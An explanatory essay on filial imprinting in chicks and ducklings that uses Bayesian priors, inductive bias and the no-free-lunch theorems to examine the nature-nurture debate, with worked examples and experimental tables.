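# Nature, Nurture and Learning Priors: What Imprinting in Ducklings and Chicks Shows about Innate Structure

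## The nature-nurture question, imprinting and what a prior is

Filial imprinting is the process by which a young bird quickly learns, without food or any other reward, to recognise and follow an object it met soon after hatching. Most research on it uses domestic chicks and mallard ducklings, which are precocial, meaning that they can see and move about soon after they hatch. The object is usually the mother, but in a laboratory it may be a rotating red box. A duckling that has spent an hour or two with the box will stay near it, call in distress when the experimenter takes it away, and avoid unfamiliar things.

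Imprinting interests psychologists and philosophers because it bears on the nature-nurture question of how much of an animal's knowledge comes from inheritance and how much from experience. The two are very hard to separate in human infants. Newborns can do little that an experimenter can measure, they constantly gain experience, and it would be unethical to rear them in the dark to prevent this. Versace and Vallortigara (2015), in *Origins of Knowledge*, give this difficulty as a reason for studying precocial animals. A chick can hatch in darkness, see its first object at a time the experimenter chooses, and show what it prefers by walking towards it.

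Suppose a duckling hatches in a dark incubator and a day later meets a moving red box. Given a choice afterwards, it goes to the red box and not to a blue cylinder. It learned which object to follow, and would have chosen the cylinder if it had met that first. But nobody taught it to follow. According to Bateson (2017), in *Imprinting and Attachment*, such a bird peeps shrilly and shuffles about with its neck stretched out when it first comes out of the dark, and stops calling when something conspicuous appears. It acts like a bird that has lost its mother, though it has never seen one. It also didn't learn when to imprint, since the readiness to do so comes in the first days of life and later fades. And it hatched with some standard for what may count as a parent. Bolhuis (1991), in *Mechanisms of Avian Imprinting*, cites an experiment from the early 1950s in which ducklings followed objects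 larger than a matchbox and pecked at smaller ones. Researchers call a preference that a young animal shows before any relevant experience after hatching a predisposition.

### From Spalding to Lorenz

The English naturalist Douglas Spalding set out to test the view, held by some psychologists of his time, that a chick must learn to judge distance by eye and that apparent instincts were really cases of very fast learning. In *Instinct, with Original Observations on Young Animals* (1873, reprinted 1902), he describes opening eggs just as the chicks began to break out and drawing little hoods over their heads before their eyes had opened. He left the hoods on for one to three days, then unhooded twenty chicks, often on a table covered with white paper and scattered with insects. Often within two minutes they were following the insects with their eyes, and within fifteen they were pecking at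 them and missing by no more than a hair's breadth.

Spalding found that chicks would follow anything that moved as soon as they could walk, and that by sight alone they followed a hen no more readily than a duck or a person. But nine chicks that had hatched in a flannel bag and had never seen a hen ran straight to a box nine or ten feet away when a hen called from inside it. Spalding concluded that chicks follow by instinct and that hearing directs them to the right object. He did not consider that the chicks may have heard a hen before hatching, since their eggs had come from under one. Later work on ducklings showed that sounds heard in the egg can matter.

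Spalding kept three other chicks hooded for nearly four days. When he removed the hoods, they fled from him, and each beat against the window like a wild bird. He believed they would have run to him a day earlier. Although the sample was small, this was an early sign of what researchers now call a sensitive period, the span of early life in which a given experience has its strongest effect. Spalding attributed the change to the birds' own development, but later researchers thought experience also played a large part.

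Spalding also thought that instincts began as associations that ancestors had learned. These left a mark on the nervous system, he believed, and offspring inherited the mark. Biologists have since dropped the inheritance of learned associations, but Spalding was right to ask how an animal could come to have knowledge that it never gathered. His paper later fell into obscurity. According to Sluckin's monograph *Imprinting and Early Learning*, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane brought it to a later generation's notice by having it reprinted in 1954.

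By then the subject was closely associated with Konrad Lorenz, an Austrian zoologist. His mentor was the German ornithologist Oskar Heinroth, who hand-reared birds of many species and published a study of duck and goose behaviour in 1911. Heinroth could not get his tame owls and ravens to breed, because they courted their keepers and ignored each other. Lorenz used such observations, and many of his own, in a 209-page paper published in 1935. Birkhead and Schulze-Hagen (2023), in *A new foundation for the study of bird behaviour*, point out that people had known of imprinting for centuries, and that Lorenz had a talent for taking over other people's ideas and eclipsing them. He still became known as the discoverer of imprinting, and he shared a Nobel Prize in 1973.

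The English word "imprinting", a translation of the German *Prägung*, dates from a shorter version of the paper, Lorenz (1937), *The Companion in the Bird's World*. This version contains the best-known kind of evidence that the bond is permanent. In 1936 Lorenz kept a greylag gosling away from other geese for over a week, until it reliably followed people, and then gave it to a turkey hen. The gosling went to the hen for warmth and followed her for a fortnight, but only while Lorenz was out of sight. Each of the three times he walked up to them, the gosling left the hen and followed him. Once it needed less warming, it abandoned her and waited at the front door for a person to come out. Lorenz called the process "totally irreversible" and compared it to the development of an embryo, in which a piece of tissue can become one organ or another only up to a certain stage.

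### Which of the claims survived

According to *A Laboratory Approach to the Study of Imprinting*, an early experimental paper by Ramsay and Hess, Lorenz held that imprinting happens very fast and only in a limited part of life, and that it is irreversible or at least hard to undo. The popular version adds that the young bird will imprint on any object. The announcement of the 1973 Nobel Prize described a duckling as imprinting on the first moving thing it sees, whether that is its mother, a cardboard box or a balloon.

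The claim that imprinting is fast has held up best, though the process is not instantaneous. Experimenters usually give a chick an hour or two with the object, but less time is enough with a strong stimulus. McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, reports that fifteen minutes with a brightly lit rotating box or cylinder left chicks with a preference that lasted at least two days. An hour of training produced about the same preference score, and the effect of the extra time showed only when the chicks spent part of the next day with a different object. Those trained for longer then kept their preference for the first object more firmly. Bateson gives a good reason why imprinting should take time. A bird cannot work out what its mother looks like from behind by looking at her from the front, so it has to see her from every side to learn to recognise her.

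The claim that imprinting is irreversible has held up less well. In the 1960s Salzen and Meyer hung a coloured ball in each chick's cage for three days, and the chicks came to prefer it to a ball of another colour. When they swapped the balls for three more days, the chicks' preference switched too. Bolhuis treats the strong claim, that a bird never transfers its attachment, as refuted by this and several similar results. A weaker claim, that the bird does not forget the first object, still stands. When Cherfas and Scott repeated the experiment and then left the chicks alone for three days, the original preference came back. Lorenz's gosling is only one case, and it supports the weaker claim as well as it supports the strong one.

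The first object a chick sees also makes a difference. Boakes and Panter gave some chicks a live hen for their first two days and others a toy windmill, then gave all of them a moving cup. Only the windmill chicks became attached to the cup. An attachment to a hen can still change, since chicks in a study by Kent switched their preference from one live hen to another within three days. How long an attachment lasts seems to depend both on what the bird has seen and on how well that fits the preferences it already had.

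Lorenz never believed that young birds would imprint on just any object. Greylag goslings would take a human keeper as a parent, but incubator-hatched curlew chicks ran away from him, even though they had never seen another living creature. Species that accept boxes and balls still prefer some objects to others. Chicks approach red and blue objects more readily than yellow and green ones, and in one experiment discs of ten to twenty centimetres across attracted them more than other objects did. Movement helps but is not essential. Textbooks describe a duckling following the first suitable thing it meets, and most of the scientific interest is in what makes a thing suitable.

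### Priors and data

Statistics has a term for what a learner brings to its evidence. A prior is the weight a learner gives to each possible hypothesis before a given body of data arrives. Somebody who picks up a coin in the street and tosses three heads in a row will still take it for an ordinary coin, because before the first toss they gave very little weight to the idea of a trick one. Bayes' rule says how the weights ought to change. For two rival hypotheses it reads:

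posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data if the first hypothesis is true, divided by their probability if the second is true. The posterior odds are the odds the learner should assign after seeing the data, and they serve as the prior odds for the next data.

An experiment by Bateson and Jaeckel, which Bolhuis describes, shows how this might apply to a chick. They trained some chicks on a red flashing light and some on a yellow one. Untrained chicks slightly preferred red. Both trained groups preferred their own colour, and the red group did so more strongly. To use invented numbers, if an untrained chick's odds are 3 to 2 in favour of red, and training multiplies the odds by 4 in favour of the colour the chick saw, the red-trained chick ends at 6 to 1 for red. The yellow-trained chick ends at 8 to 3 for yellow, a clear but weaker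 preference, as in the experiment. This does not prove that chicks do Bayesian arithmetic, since a fixed bonus for red added to the effect of training would give the same ordering.

A prior is one form of inductive bias, which is anything in a learner, other than the data, that makes it favour some generalisations over others. The wiring of an artificial neural network can be another. A convolutional network, a common design for recognising images, applies the same small filters at every position in a picture. It therefore tends to treat a cat in the corner like a cat in the middle, although nobody has given it a list of weighted hypotheses.

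In these terms, nature supplies the prior and nurture supplies the data. Versace, Martinho-Truswell, Kacelnik and Vallortigara (2018) described imprinting this way in *Priors in Animal and Artificial Intelligence*, where they argued that suitable priors drive early learning in precocial species and could also help machines cope with unfamiliar situations. Wang, Vasas and colleagues (2025), who studied how chicks generalise from one colour to others, describe predispositions as "evolutionarily acquired biases, or priors". Treating a preference as a prior also allows us to consider its strength, which we would miss by asking only whether it is innate. A learner with a strong prior needs much more contrary evidence to change its mind than one with a weak prior. *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals*, a Queen Mary University of London news item on recent modelling work, describes the biases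 of newborn chicks and turtles as widespread but weak and short-lived, and suggests that animals choose well by combining many of them.

The translation is not perfect, though. A prior is only prior to some particular data. If an experimenter shows a chick its first object on day one, the prior for that experiment includes everything that has already acted on the bird, and some of that may be experience in the egg. To find a prior at hatching is therefore not yet to show that it came from the genes. (There is a long dispute over whether "innate" is a useful word at all, for much this reason.)

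Timing also makes it difficult to treat the bias as a prior. Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn trained day-old chicks on either a red box or a stuffed jungle fowl, and exposed a third group only to white light. In all three groups, the preference for the fowl was stronger a day after this treatment than two hours after it, so part of the bias appeared after the training experience. Bolhuis takes this as a sign of two separate systems, one that learns and one that draws chicks to hen-like objects, rather than a single set of weights that experience updates.

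Nature also influences which data a chick learns from. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) describes an experiment in which chicks were exposed to a red or a yellow stimulus and could then press a pedal to see either colour. After fifteen minutes of exposure they worked to see the new colour, but after an hour they worked to see the familiar one. A chick with that habit would seek new views of its mother early on and then settle for familiar ones, so it would be choosing its own training set by a rule nobody had taught it. The act of following has no obvious place in the mapping, because it is neither a belief about the world nor evidence.

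### What empiricists denied

Nativists hold that much of what a mind knows depends on specific innate structure, while empiricists hold that little of it does. Empiricists also have a reputation for thinking that the mind starts as a blank slate, a phrase with two meanings. In the strict sense, a blank slate is a learner that starts with no content and no preference among hypotheses. Such a learner provably could not generalise from its data. In the weaker, historical sense, the mind starts without ideas but has inborn faculties, such as memory.

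John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher most often credited with the blank slate, held the weaker view. Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, argues that when Locke calls the mind blank, he means that it has no ideas until it gets them through the senses. Locke took it for granted that people are born able to store ideas, combine them and reflect on them.

Buckner uses this to separate radical from moderate empiricism. He bases the radical kind on a formula from the nativist psychologist Gary Marcus, who writes cognition as f(a, r, k, e), where a stands for algorithms, r for formats of representation, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. On Marcus's account, an empiricist sets k and r to zero, keeps a as small as possible and leaves the rest to e. Buckner objects that hardly anyone has believed this. A mind without any structure would learn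 nothing. Even the behaviourists, who tried to explain behaviour by conditioning, had to assume inborn needs, reflexes and habits of attention before any conditioning could start, as the philosopher W. V. Quine remarked.

Moderate empiricism, which Buckner defends and calls origin empiricism, says that the mind's simple concepts all come from the senses, through innate machinery that works on any subject matter. On this view, empiricists and nativists agree that a great deal is innate but disagree about how many of the innate parts are specific to one domain. The parts range from general ones, such as an all-purpose memory, to highly specific ones. Buckner puts Lorenz's innate releasing mechanisms at the specific end. They respond to one narrow pattern of stimulation, as a lock does to its key.

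Both empiricists and nativists can find some support in imprinting. A moderate empiricist can point out that the memory involved looks fairly general, since chicks that had imprinted on an object later learned faster than other chicks to tell it from a new one when food was the reward. A liking for big, bright, moving things is not very specific either. A nativist can reply that Bateson calls imprinting "tightly constrained learning", and that a system which learns one kind of thing, in the first days of life, in order to stay near a parent, is about as specialised as learning gets. Much depends on how specific the predispositions are. Empiricists can easily accept a chick that favours red over yellow, but a chick that favours the arrangement of a head on a neck without ever having seen one would be harder for them to explain. Buckner limits what either side can conclude from imprinting by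 noting that the modern debate is mainly about human minds and those of a few other flexible species. Some animals could rely largely on innate representations without that making empiricism false of people.

### Innate and heritable

Newspapers often treat nature and nurture as shares of a total, as in "intelligence is 50 per cent genetic". Figures like that are estimates of heritability, and they answer another question. McCrory (2026), in *An age-old question*, reviewing a book on the debate by the psychologist Eric Turkheimer, explains heritability as how much of the difference in an outcome goes with genetic differences. As a formula it is the genetic variance in a population divided by the total variance:

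H² = V(genetic) / V(total)

Heritability concerns why the members of a population differ in a trait, not how any one of them came to have it.

An innate trait can have a heritability close to zero, as the number of fingers on a human hand shows. Genes guide the growth of the fingers, and people do not learn to have five. But nearly everybody has the same number, and many of those who have fewer lost the others in accidents, so genetic differences explain very little of the variation. Following in ducklings may well be similar. If practically every healthy duckling does it, there is hardly any variation for genetic differences to explain.

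Other predispositions do vary. Kovach and his collaborators bred Japanese quail over several generations for the colours that untrained chicks preferred, and the preferences shifted. Selection can only shift a preference if parents pass on some of their differences to their offspring, so the colour preference in those quail was both unlearned and heritable. Nobody can run such a breeding experiment on people, and Turkheimer thinks that nature and nurture are "irredeemably confounded" in human behaviour. In quail, researchers can test both heritability and learning, but they need different experiments. Breeding tests whether inherited differences explain why one chick likes blue more than another, and raising a chick in the dark tests whether it needs to see blue before it can prefer it.

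## Why no learner can generalise from a blank slate

A duckling that has followed its mother all morning has seen her from certain angles and in a certain light. In the afternoon it still follows her, although the light has changed and she is facing another way. It has generalised beyond its experience, because the morning's views don't guarantee that this is the same bird. All useful learning requires generalising like this, which a blank slate in the strict sense could never do. The reasons have more to do with logic than with brains, so they apply to ducklings, people and machines.

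### Hume's problem of induction

The Scottish philosopher David Hume set out the difficulty in 1739. People expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because past loaves have, and Hume asked what reasoning supports that inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument as a dilemma. The inference relies on the principle that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. Pure reasoning cannot prove this principle, because we can suppose without contradiction that nature will change tomorrow. Experience cannot support it either, because we would have to assume the principle to infer that it will keep working from the fact that it has worked so far.

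Hume did not think people could or should stop making such inferences. He attributed them to custom and called them "a species of natural instincts" that no reasoning can produce or prevent. Hume is closely associated with empiricism and traced every idea back to the senses, but he did not think the senses supplied the tendency to expect past patterns to continue.

In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman made the problem harder. He defined an object as "grue" if someone observes it before a certain date and it is green, or if no one does and it is blue. Every emerald seen before that date is both green and grue. A learner who generalises from "green" expects emeralds first seen after the date to be green, while one who generalises from "grue" expects them to be blue. Both assume that the future will resemble the past. According to *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026),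 we choose the respects in which we take the future to resemble the past, and induction does not certify that choice.

A laboratory chick faces a more ordinary version of this problem. If it spends its first day with a red box turning in the corner of its pen, it could come to prefer red things, boxes, turning things or whatever is in that corner. All of these preferences fit the day's experience perfectly.

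### An unbiased learner, worked through

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell brought the problem into machine learning in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), where he considered a learner with no inductive bias. It starts with every conceivable rule as a candidate, discards those the data contradict, and does not rank those that remain.

To see what happens to it, suppose a young bird has to sort objects into parents and non-parents, and can notice only whether an object is moving or still, red or blue, and large or small. (Real chicks do not get labelled examples like these.) That makes 2³ = 8 kinds of object. A rule answers yes or no for each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The bird then finds out about five of the eight kinds:

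| Object | Parent? |
|---|---|
| moving, red, large | yes |
| moving, blue, large | yes |
| moving, red, small | no |
| still, red, small | no |
| still, blue, small | no |

Each answer halves the number of rules still standing, from 256 to 128 and so on down to 8. These eight agree about everything the bird has seen. On the other three kinds of object they give every possible combination of answers:

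| Rule | moving, blue, small | still, red, large | still, blue, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes | yes |
| 5 | yes | no | no |
| 6 | yes | no | yes |
| 7 | yes | yes | no |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes |

Every column has four yeses and four noes, so the surviving rules are evenly split on each unseen object. More data would not change this. A sixth example would leave four rules, split two against two on each of the remaining objects, and a seventh would leave two rules that give opposite answers for the last one. The bird would remember the objects it had seen but have no basis for predicting the next.

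Most people who look at the table will feel that some rules are better than others. Rule 4 amounts to "large things are parents" and rule 1 to "large moving things are parents", while rule 7 has no short description. But all eight rules fit the five examples equally well, so the preference must come from the reader rather than the examples.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, turned this kind of counting into a general theorem, one of several that now go by the name "no free lunch". The simplest version assumes the following:

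- There are finitely many possible inputs, each with one of two labels, and the training data leave at least one input unseen.
- A learning algorithm is a fixed recipe that takes the training data, and nothing else, and returns a rule.
- Only inputs outside the training data count towards its error.
- Every wrong answer costs the same, and right answers cost nothing (the "zero-one" loss).
- The average gives equal weight to every possible way of labelling the inputs.

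Under these assumptions every learning algorithm has the same average error, which is what a coin toss would achieve:

average error on unseen inputs = 1/2

The table already shows the idea behind the proof. For every labelling under which an algorithm predicts an unseen input correctly, there is another that differs only on that input and makes the prediction wrong. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give a similar example, in which someone predicts whether a bowl of oatmeal will taste good from its temperature, colour and smell. After they have tasted six of the eight kinds of bowl, four labellings of the other two are possible. Whatever the learner guesses, both guesses are right under one labelling, only one is right under two of them, and neither is right under the fourth.

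Cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning algorithms, holds back part of the data and keeps the algorithm that does best on it. Wolpert proved the counterintuitive result that "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the algorithm that does worst, is exactly as good on average. This result depends on how errors are measured. Wolpert found that under some measures, such as squared error, algorithms differ even before any assumption is made about the world. For example, if a label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a guess of 0.5 always has a squared error of 0.25, while a guess of 0 or 1 has an average squared error of 0.5. Guessing 0.5 does better only because it hedges, not because the algorithm has learned anything about the label.

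Critics have mostly attacked the equal weighting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, following earlier computer scientists, that to weight all labellings equally is to assume a world in which nothing can be learned, since however much data comes in, the next label is still fifty-fifty. It is then no surprise that all learners do equally badly. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, answers that he never advocated such a distribution and used it as a tool. He stresses a formula that holds for any distribution, and which in simplified form reads:

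expected score = Σ P(f) × (the algorithm's score when f is the truth)

The sum runs over all possible truths f, and P(f) is how probable each one is in the world where the algorithm has to work. An algorithm does well if it scores highly on the truths that are probable there. Knowing only that the real distribution is uneven doesn't help, because an uneven distribution could just as easily favour a rival algorithm.

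Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this misplaces the burden of proof, and that Wolpert needs to justify averaging over worlds at all. They still accept a weaker result, which doesn't need the equal weighting. For any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well. No learner is universal, so each must have a bias that suits it to some situations and not others.

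This dispute matters less for the blank slate than one might expect. Wolpert's theorem averages over worlds, but Mitchell's unbiased learner cannot generalise in any of them, however orderly. Even if nature follows the rule that large things are parents, a bird that gives equal weight to all 256 rules will still put the odds at fifty-fifty for every kind of object it has not met.

### How much a prior counts

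Bayes' rule makes it possible to say how much bias is enough. For a single hypothesis H and evidence E, rather than two rivals, it reads:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. The unbiased bird starts with P(H) = 1/256 for every rule. The five examples have probability 1 under each of the eight rules that fit them and 0 under the rest, so P(E) is 8/256 and each of those eight rules ends up with a probability of 1/8.

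If the bird instead starts with a slight preference, it can learn from the same five examples. Suppose it gives "large things are parents" a probability of 0.1 and spreads the other 0.9 evenly over the remaining 255 rules. After the five examples, the favoured rule has a probability of 0.80, even though the bird began by thinking it was probably false. The bird is now 89 per cent sure that a large, red object is a parent even if it is standing still. Without the initial preference, the examples would have taught it nothing about objects it had not seen.

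Priors also differ in strength. Suppose a duckling is learning how often its distress call brings its mother. A common way to describe its starting beliefs is a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which spreads belief over all the possible success rates. The two numbers work like a successes and b failures that the learner has seen in advance. After s successes in n trials, the mean estimate is:

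(a + s) / (a + b + n)

Beta(1, 1) treats every success rate as equally likely, and Beta(50, 50) is a firm belief that the rate is close to a half.

| Prior | After 9 successes in 10 | After 900 successes in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 10/12 = 0.83 | 901/1,002 = 0.90 |
| Beta(50, 50) | 59/110 = 0.54 | 950/1,100 = 0.86 |

After ten trials the two learners disagree badly, and after a thousand they nearly agree. A young bird that has to settle on a parent within a few hours is closer to the ten-trial case, where the prior does much of the work. (Researchers have modelled colour imprinting in chicks as the updating of a prior.)

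Beta(1, 1) is flat over success rates, but it is not a blank slate, because a learner that starts there assumes that one rate lies behind all the trials. A learner with no preferences in the strict sense gives equal weight to every possible sequence of successes and failures, and so it cannot learn from experience. Even after a thousand successes in a row, it will estimate the probability of another success at 0.5, the same prediction as someone who is certain they are watching a fair coin. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the logician George Boole saw in 1854 that, with equal weights of this sort, past draws from a bag of balls have no bearing on future ones.

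Evidence can raise a very small prior, but not a prior of exactly zero. Suppose a hypothesis starts at odds of one to a million, and each new observation favours it ten to one. After six observations the odds are even, and after nine they are a thousand to one in its favour. If the odds start at zero, Bayes' rule multiplies zero by some number at each observation, so they stay at zero. This makes some experiments hard to interpret. If a bird has not changed its expectations after a week of contrary evidence, it may have given the alternative no weight at all, or so little that a week was too short, or it may have stopped learning.

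### Where a bias can sit

Few learners have an explicit list of weighted hypotheses, so researchers need other ways to recognise a bias. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) give two signs: the learner makes inferences that go beyond its training data, and there are limits on what it can learn from that data. Almost any part of a learner could be the source of a bias.

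The best-known place for a learner's biases is its architecture, meaning its parts and how they connect. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes how to turn a network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer into a convolutional network, by removing many of the connections and forcing others to share the same strength. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) treats this kind of design as a set of assumptions about the answer, made before any observation. If Bolhuis is right that chicks have one system for learning about objects and another that draws them to hen-like things, that division is a bias in their architecture. A chick with only the learning system would have less reason to imprint on a hen rather than a box.

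Bias can also lie in the starting weights, the strengths of the connections before training. Untrained chicks slightly prefer red to yellow, and this preference most likely lies in connections present at hatching. Activity before hatching may shape some of these connections. Wood and colleagues point to retinal waves, spontaneous activity that sweeps across the retina before an animal sees. The waves are compact and move along continuous paths, much as objects do. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found that even before training, when its weights were random, the language model GPT-2 produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than chance would. A trained copy produced them even more often.

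The learning rule determines how experience changes the weights. In many animals, including birds before they hatch, a connection between two neurons grows stronger or weaker depending on when they fire. Wood and colleagues think this rule favours continuity in time, which would help a chick link successive views of one object. Most artificial networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the error. In a simple linear model with more weights than data points, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest weights. Goldblum and colleagues believe that in deep networks the learning rule matters much less than the architecture.

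What a learner is trying to achieve also shapes what it learns. A chick finds closeness to the imprinted object rewarding in itself. A bird that cared only about food would learn something quite different from the same morning with the same hen. For neural networks, Wilson describes how to move the convolutional bias from the wiring into the objective. The network keeps all its connections, but the objective penalises it for using those that a convolutional network would lack, and for differences between weights that a convolutional network would share. The network then favours convolutional solutions without being restricted to them.

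A learner's attention determines which data it has. Large, moving objects attract chicks, and the pedal-pressing chicks in McCabe's account sought a new colour early in training and the familiar one later. Language models also differ in which data they can use. A GPT model can use only the words before the one it is predicting, while Google's BERT can use the words on both sides.

Finally, what a learner learns depends a lot on when it stops learning. A chick's readiness to imprint fades after the first days, and Wood and colleagues speculate that the end of such periods could make an early expectation resistant to later evidence. Engineers deliberately do something similar when they train neural networks. *Inductive Bias*, a set of BYU lecture slides, recommends testing a network on held-back data during training, stopping when its results no longer improve, and keeping the best version.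 Stopping early gives the network less time to fit accidental patterns in its training data.

A chick could have a strong tendency to become attached to a hen because of what it looks at and when it stops learning, without being born with a picture of a hen. People who ask whether knowledge is innate tend to look for something like that stored picture, which only the starting weights would naturally hold.

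### Is a taste for simplicity enough?

The induction argument rules out only a strict blank slate. A moderate empiricist can accept it and reply that the learner needs only one very general bias, a preference for simple explanations, and can learn everything else from the data.

Goldblum and colleagues make the best case for this view. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. Most strings can't be shortened much. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of the strings of a given length can be shortened by k bits, so fewer than one in half a million can be shortened by 20 bits. A uniform average over all possible datasets is therefore almost entirely an average over noise. The real datasets that Goldblum and colleagues examined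 compressed well, which would be nearly impossible if their labels had been drawn uniformly at random.

They then showed that networks share this preference for simplicity. They took tables of data, on airline delays for example, turned each column into a pixel, and gave these meaningless pictures to small convolutional networks. Such networks are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. That was false here, but the networks still predicted well. In another test, the language model GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas.

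A standard result in learning theory connects such a preference to success on new cases. With probability 1 − δ:

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here n is the number of independent training cases and P is the prior weight of the rule that the learner settled on. Suppose the prior halves with every extra bit it takes to write a rule down. With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.07 for a rule of 10 bits, 0.19 for one of 100 bits and 0.59 for one of 1,000 bits, which is no guarantee at all. The formula limits only the gap between old and new cases, however. If the labels are noise, no short rule will fit the training cases, and the learner has nothing to carry over. (The new cases may also repeat old ones, which is partly why the result does not contradict Wolpert's theorem.)

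Wolpert is not persuaded by this argument. He thinks that anyone who prefers short programs has assumed a particular prior, and that it is no surprise if some learners then do better than others. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends the preference for simplicity and openly makes the same assumption, stating that induction provably works given a general bias towards structured environments. Wolpert had concluded in an earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, that anyone who trains a network and expects it to generalise is making an assumption about the physical universe. This is consistent with the findings of Goldblum and colleagues, who think the assumption is true of our universe, and the evidence from real datasets supports them.

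There are three reasons to hesitate before extending this to a chick. First, simplicity depends on vocabulary. Somebody whose basic words were "grue" and its counterpart for blue would find "green" complicated, since they would need a date to define it. Changing the programming language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters with a million examples but could matter a great deal to a bird with one morning's experience. Second, simple rules can disagree. In the table above, "large things are parents" needs one feature and "large moving things are parents" needs two, so a preference for simplicity favours the first rule, but a chick with a special interest in movement might do better with the second. Third, a preference for simple patterns cannot explain why a chick wants to be near anything. It could help the bird recognise the red box from a new angle,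 but it would not make the bird follow it.

### Specificity, strength and origin

Every learner has some bias, so the more useful questions are how specific the bias is, how strong it is and where it came from. These can vary independently. A bias towards simple patterns is very general. A bias towards red is narrower, though it might apply to food as well as to parents, and a bias towards the shape of a hen's head would be narrower still. Any of these biases could be weak enough for an hour's experience to overturn, or strong enough to last for life.

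Wilson divides biases by strength into restriction biases, which rule some solutions out, and soft biases, which only make them less favoured. In his running example of curve fitting, a second-degree polynomial cannot follow complicated data, while a fifteenth-degree one can follow almost anything but is likely to bend in the wrong places when there are few points. Wilson kept all fifteen powers but added a penalty that grows with the power, so that the curve bends only as much as needed to fit the data. Across three problems and a range of data sizes, this did at least as well as both of the others. He also cites work on networks for data with symmetries, such as molecules that stay the same when rotated. In that work, a soft preference for the symmetry was often as good as building it in, and much better when the symmetry was only approximate.

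If this carries over to animals, a learner with plenty of time should do best with a soft bias, one that it can unlearn. But a young bird could die while gathering the evidence, and if hens have looked much the same for thousands of generations, it would gain little by staying open-minded about them. The value of a soft bias therefore depends on how stable the world is and how harmful mistakes are, and Wilson's curves do not show whether a duckling should have a soft bias or a fixed one.

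The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a committed nativist, argues that learning and innateness were never opposites. In *5 myths about learning and innateness* (2022), he gives imprinting as a well-known case of what the ethologist Peter Marler called innately guided learning, in which built-in machinery directs the animal to particular information. More machinery of this kind would let an animal learn more. Marcus also offers a regress argument. Some ways of learning are themselves learned, as when a student discovers that spacing out revision helps. But the student needed some way of learning to discover that, and the chain has to end in a mechanism that nobody learned. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* raises the same difficulty for anyone who hopes to choose their assumptions by a neutral method, since the method will have assumptions too.

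The regress argument is sound, but it proves less than Marcus's conclusion that anyone who believes in learning is "already, like it or not, a nativist" suggests. On his definition, a nativist need only think that something nontrivial is innate, even if it is entirely general, so Buckner's moderate empiricist and Locke would both qualify. The argument shows that the regress ends somewhere, but not whether it ends in a detailed template of a hen or just a learning rule and some waves of activity in the retina. A bias that is present at hatching may also come from experience in the egg as well as from the genes, just as a network's starting weights may come from an engineer, earlier training data or a search over many simulated lifetimes.

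## Preferences of birds that have seen nothing

To find out how much a newly hatched chick innately prefers the features of a hen, researchers hatch it in darkness and keep it there until the test. The first things it sees are two objects at opposite ends of a runway. The experimenter measures how long it stays near each one or, if the chick is in a running wheel, how far it runs towards each. If the objects are equally attractive, a group of chicks should average about 50 per cent of the total time or distance for each. Experimenters also swap the objects' positions from chick to chick, so that they don't mistake a habit of turning left for a preference. They can test each chick only once, because the test itself gives it visual experience.

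If chicks favour one object in such a test, they did not learn that preference by looking at things after hatching. Identifying what attracts them to the object is harder. A chick that prefers a stuffed hen to a red box might be drawn to hens, feathers, brown things or complicated outlines. Most of the effort in designing the test therefore goes into the second object, which should match the first in everything except the feature under test.

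### The head of a hen

In 1988 Johnson and Horn tested which part of a stuffed jungle fowl, a model of the chicken's wild ancestor, attracts chicks. As Bolhuis describes it, they put day-old chicks in running wheels in the dark for two hours, and a day later let them choose between an intact fowl and one of a series of damaged ones. One had its wings, head, rump and legs in the wrong places. The most damaged was a rotating box covered with small pieces of a fowl's skin. The chicks preferred the intact fowl to the box, but not to any version that still had a recognisable part of a fowl. They also did not prefer it to a head and neck mounted on a box, which suggested that the head region was what attracted them. When Johnson and Horn then paired the fowl with a stuffed duck or with a stuffed polecat, an animal that preys on chickens, the chicks had no preference.

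Much of this argument rests on chicks failing to prefer one thing to another. The tie between fowl and polecat could mean that chicks like both heads equally. It could also mean that they liked the polecat for some other reason, or that the experiment was too small to reveal a difference. Rosa-Salva, Mayer and Vallortigara (2019), in *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks*, pointed out that nobody had directly compared an animal whose head was visible with a similar one whose head was hidden. They did so with ducks and polecats, and also tested a hen and a chick against scrambled versions of themselves:

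| First object | Second object | Chicks | Running towards the first | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hen | scrambled hen | 12 | 63% | 0.83 |
| chick | scrambled chick | 10 | 60% | 0.79 |
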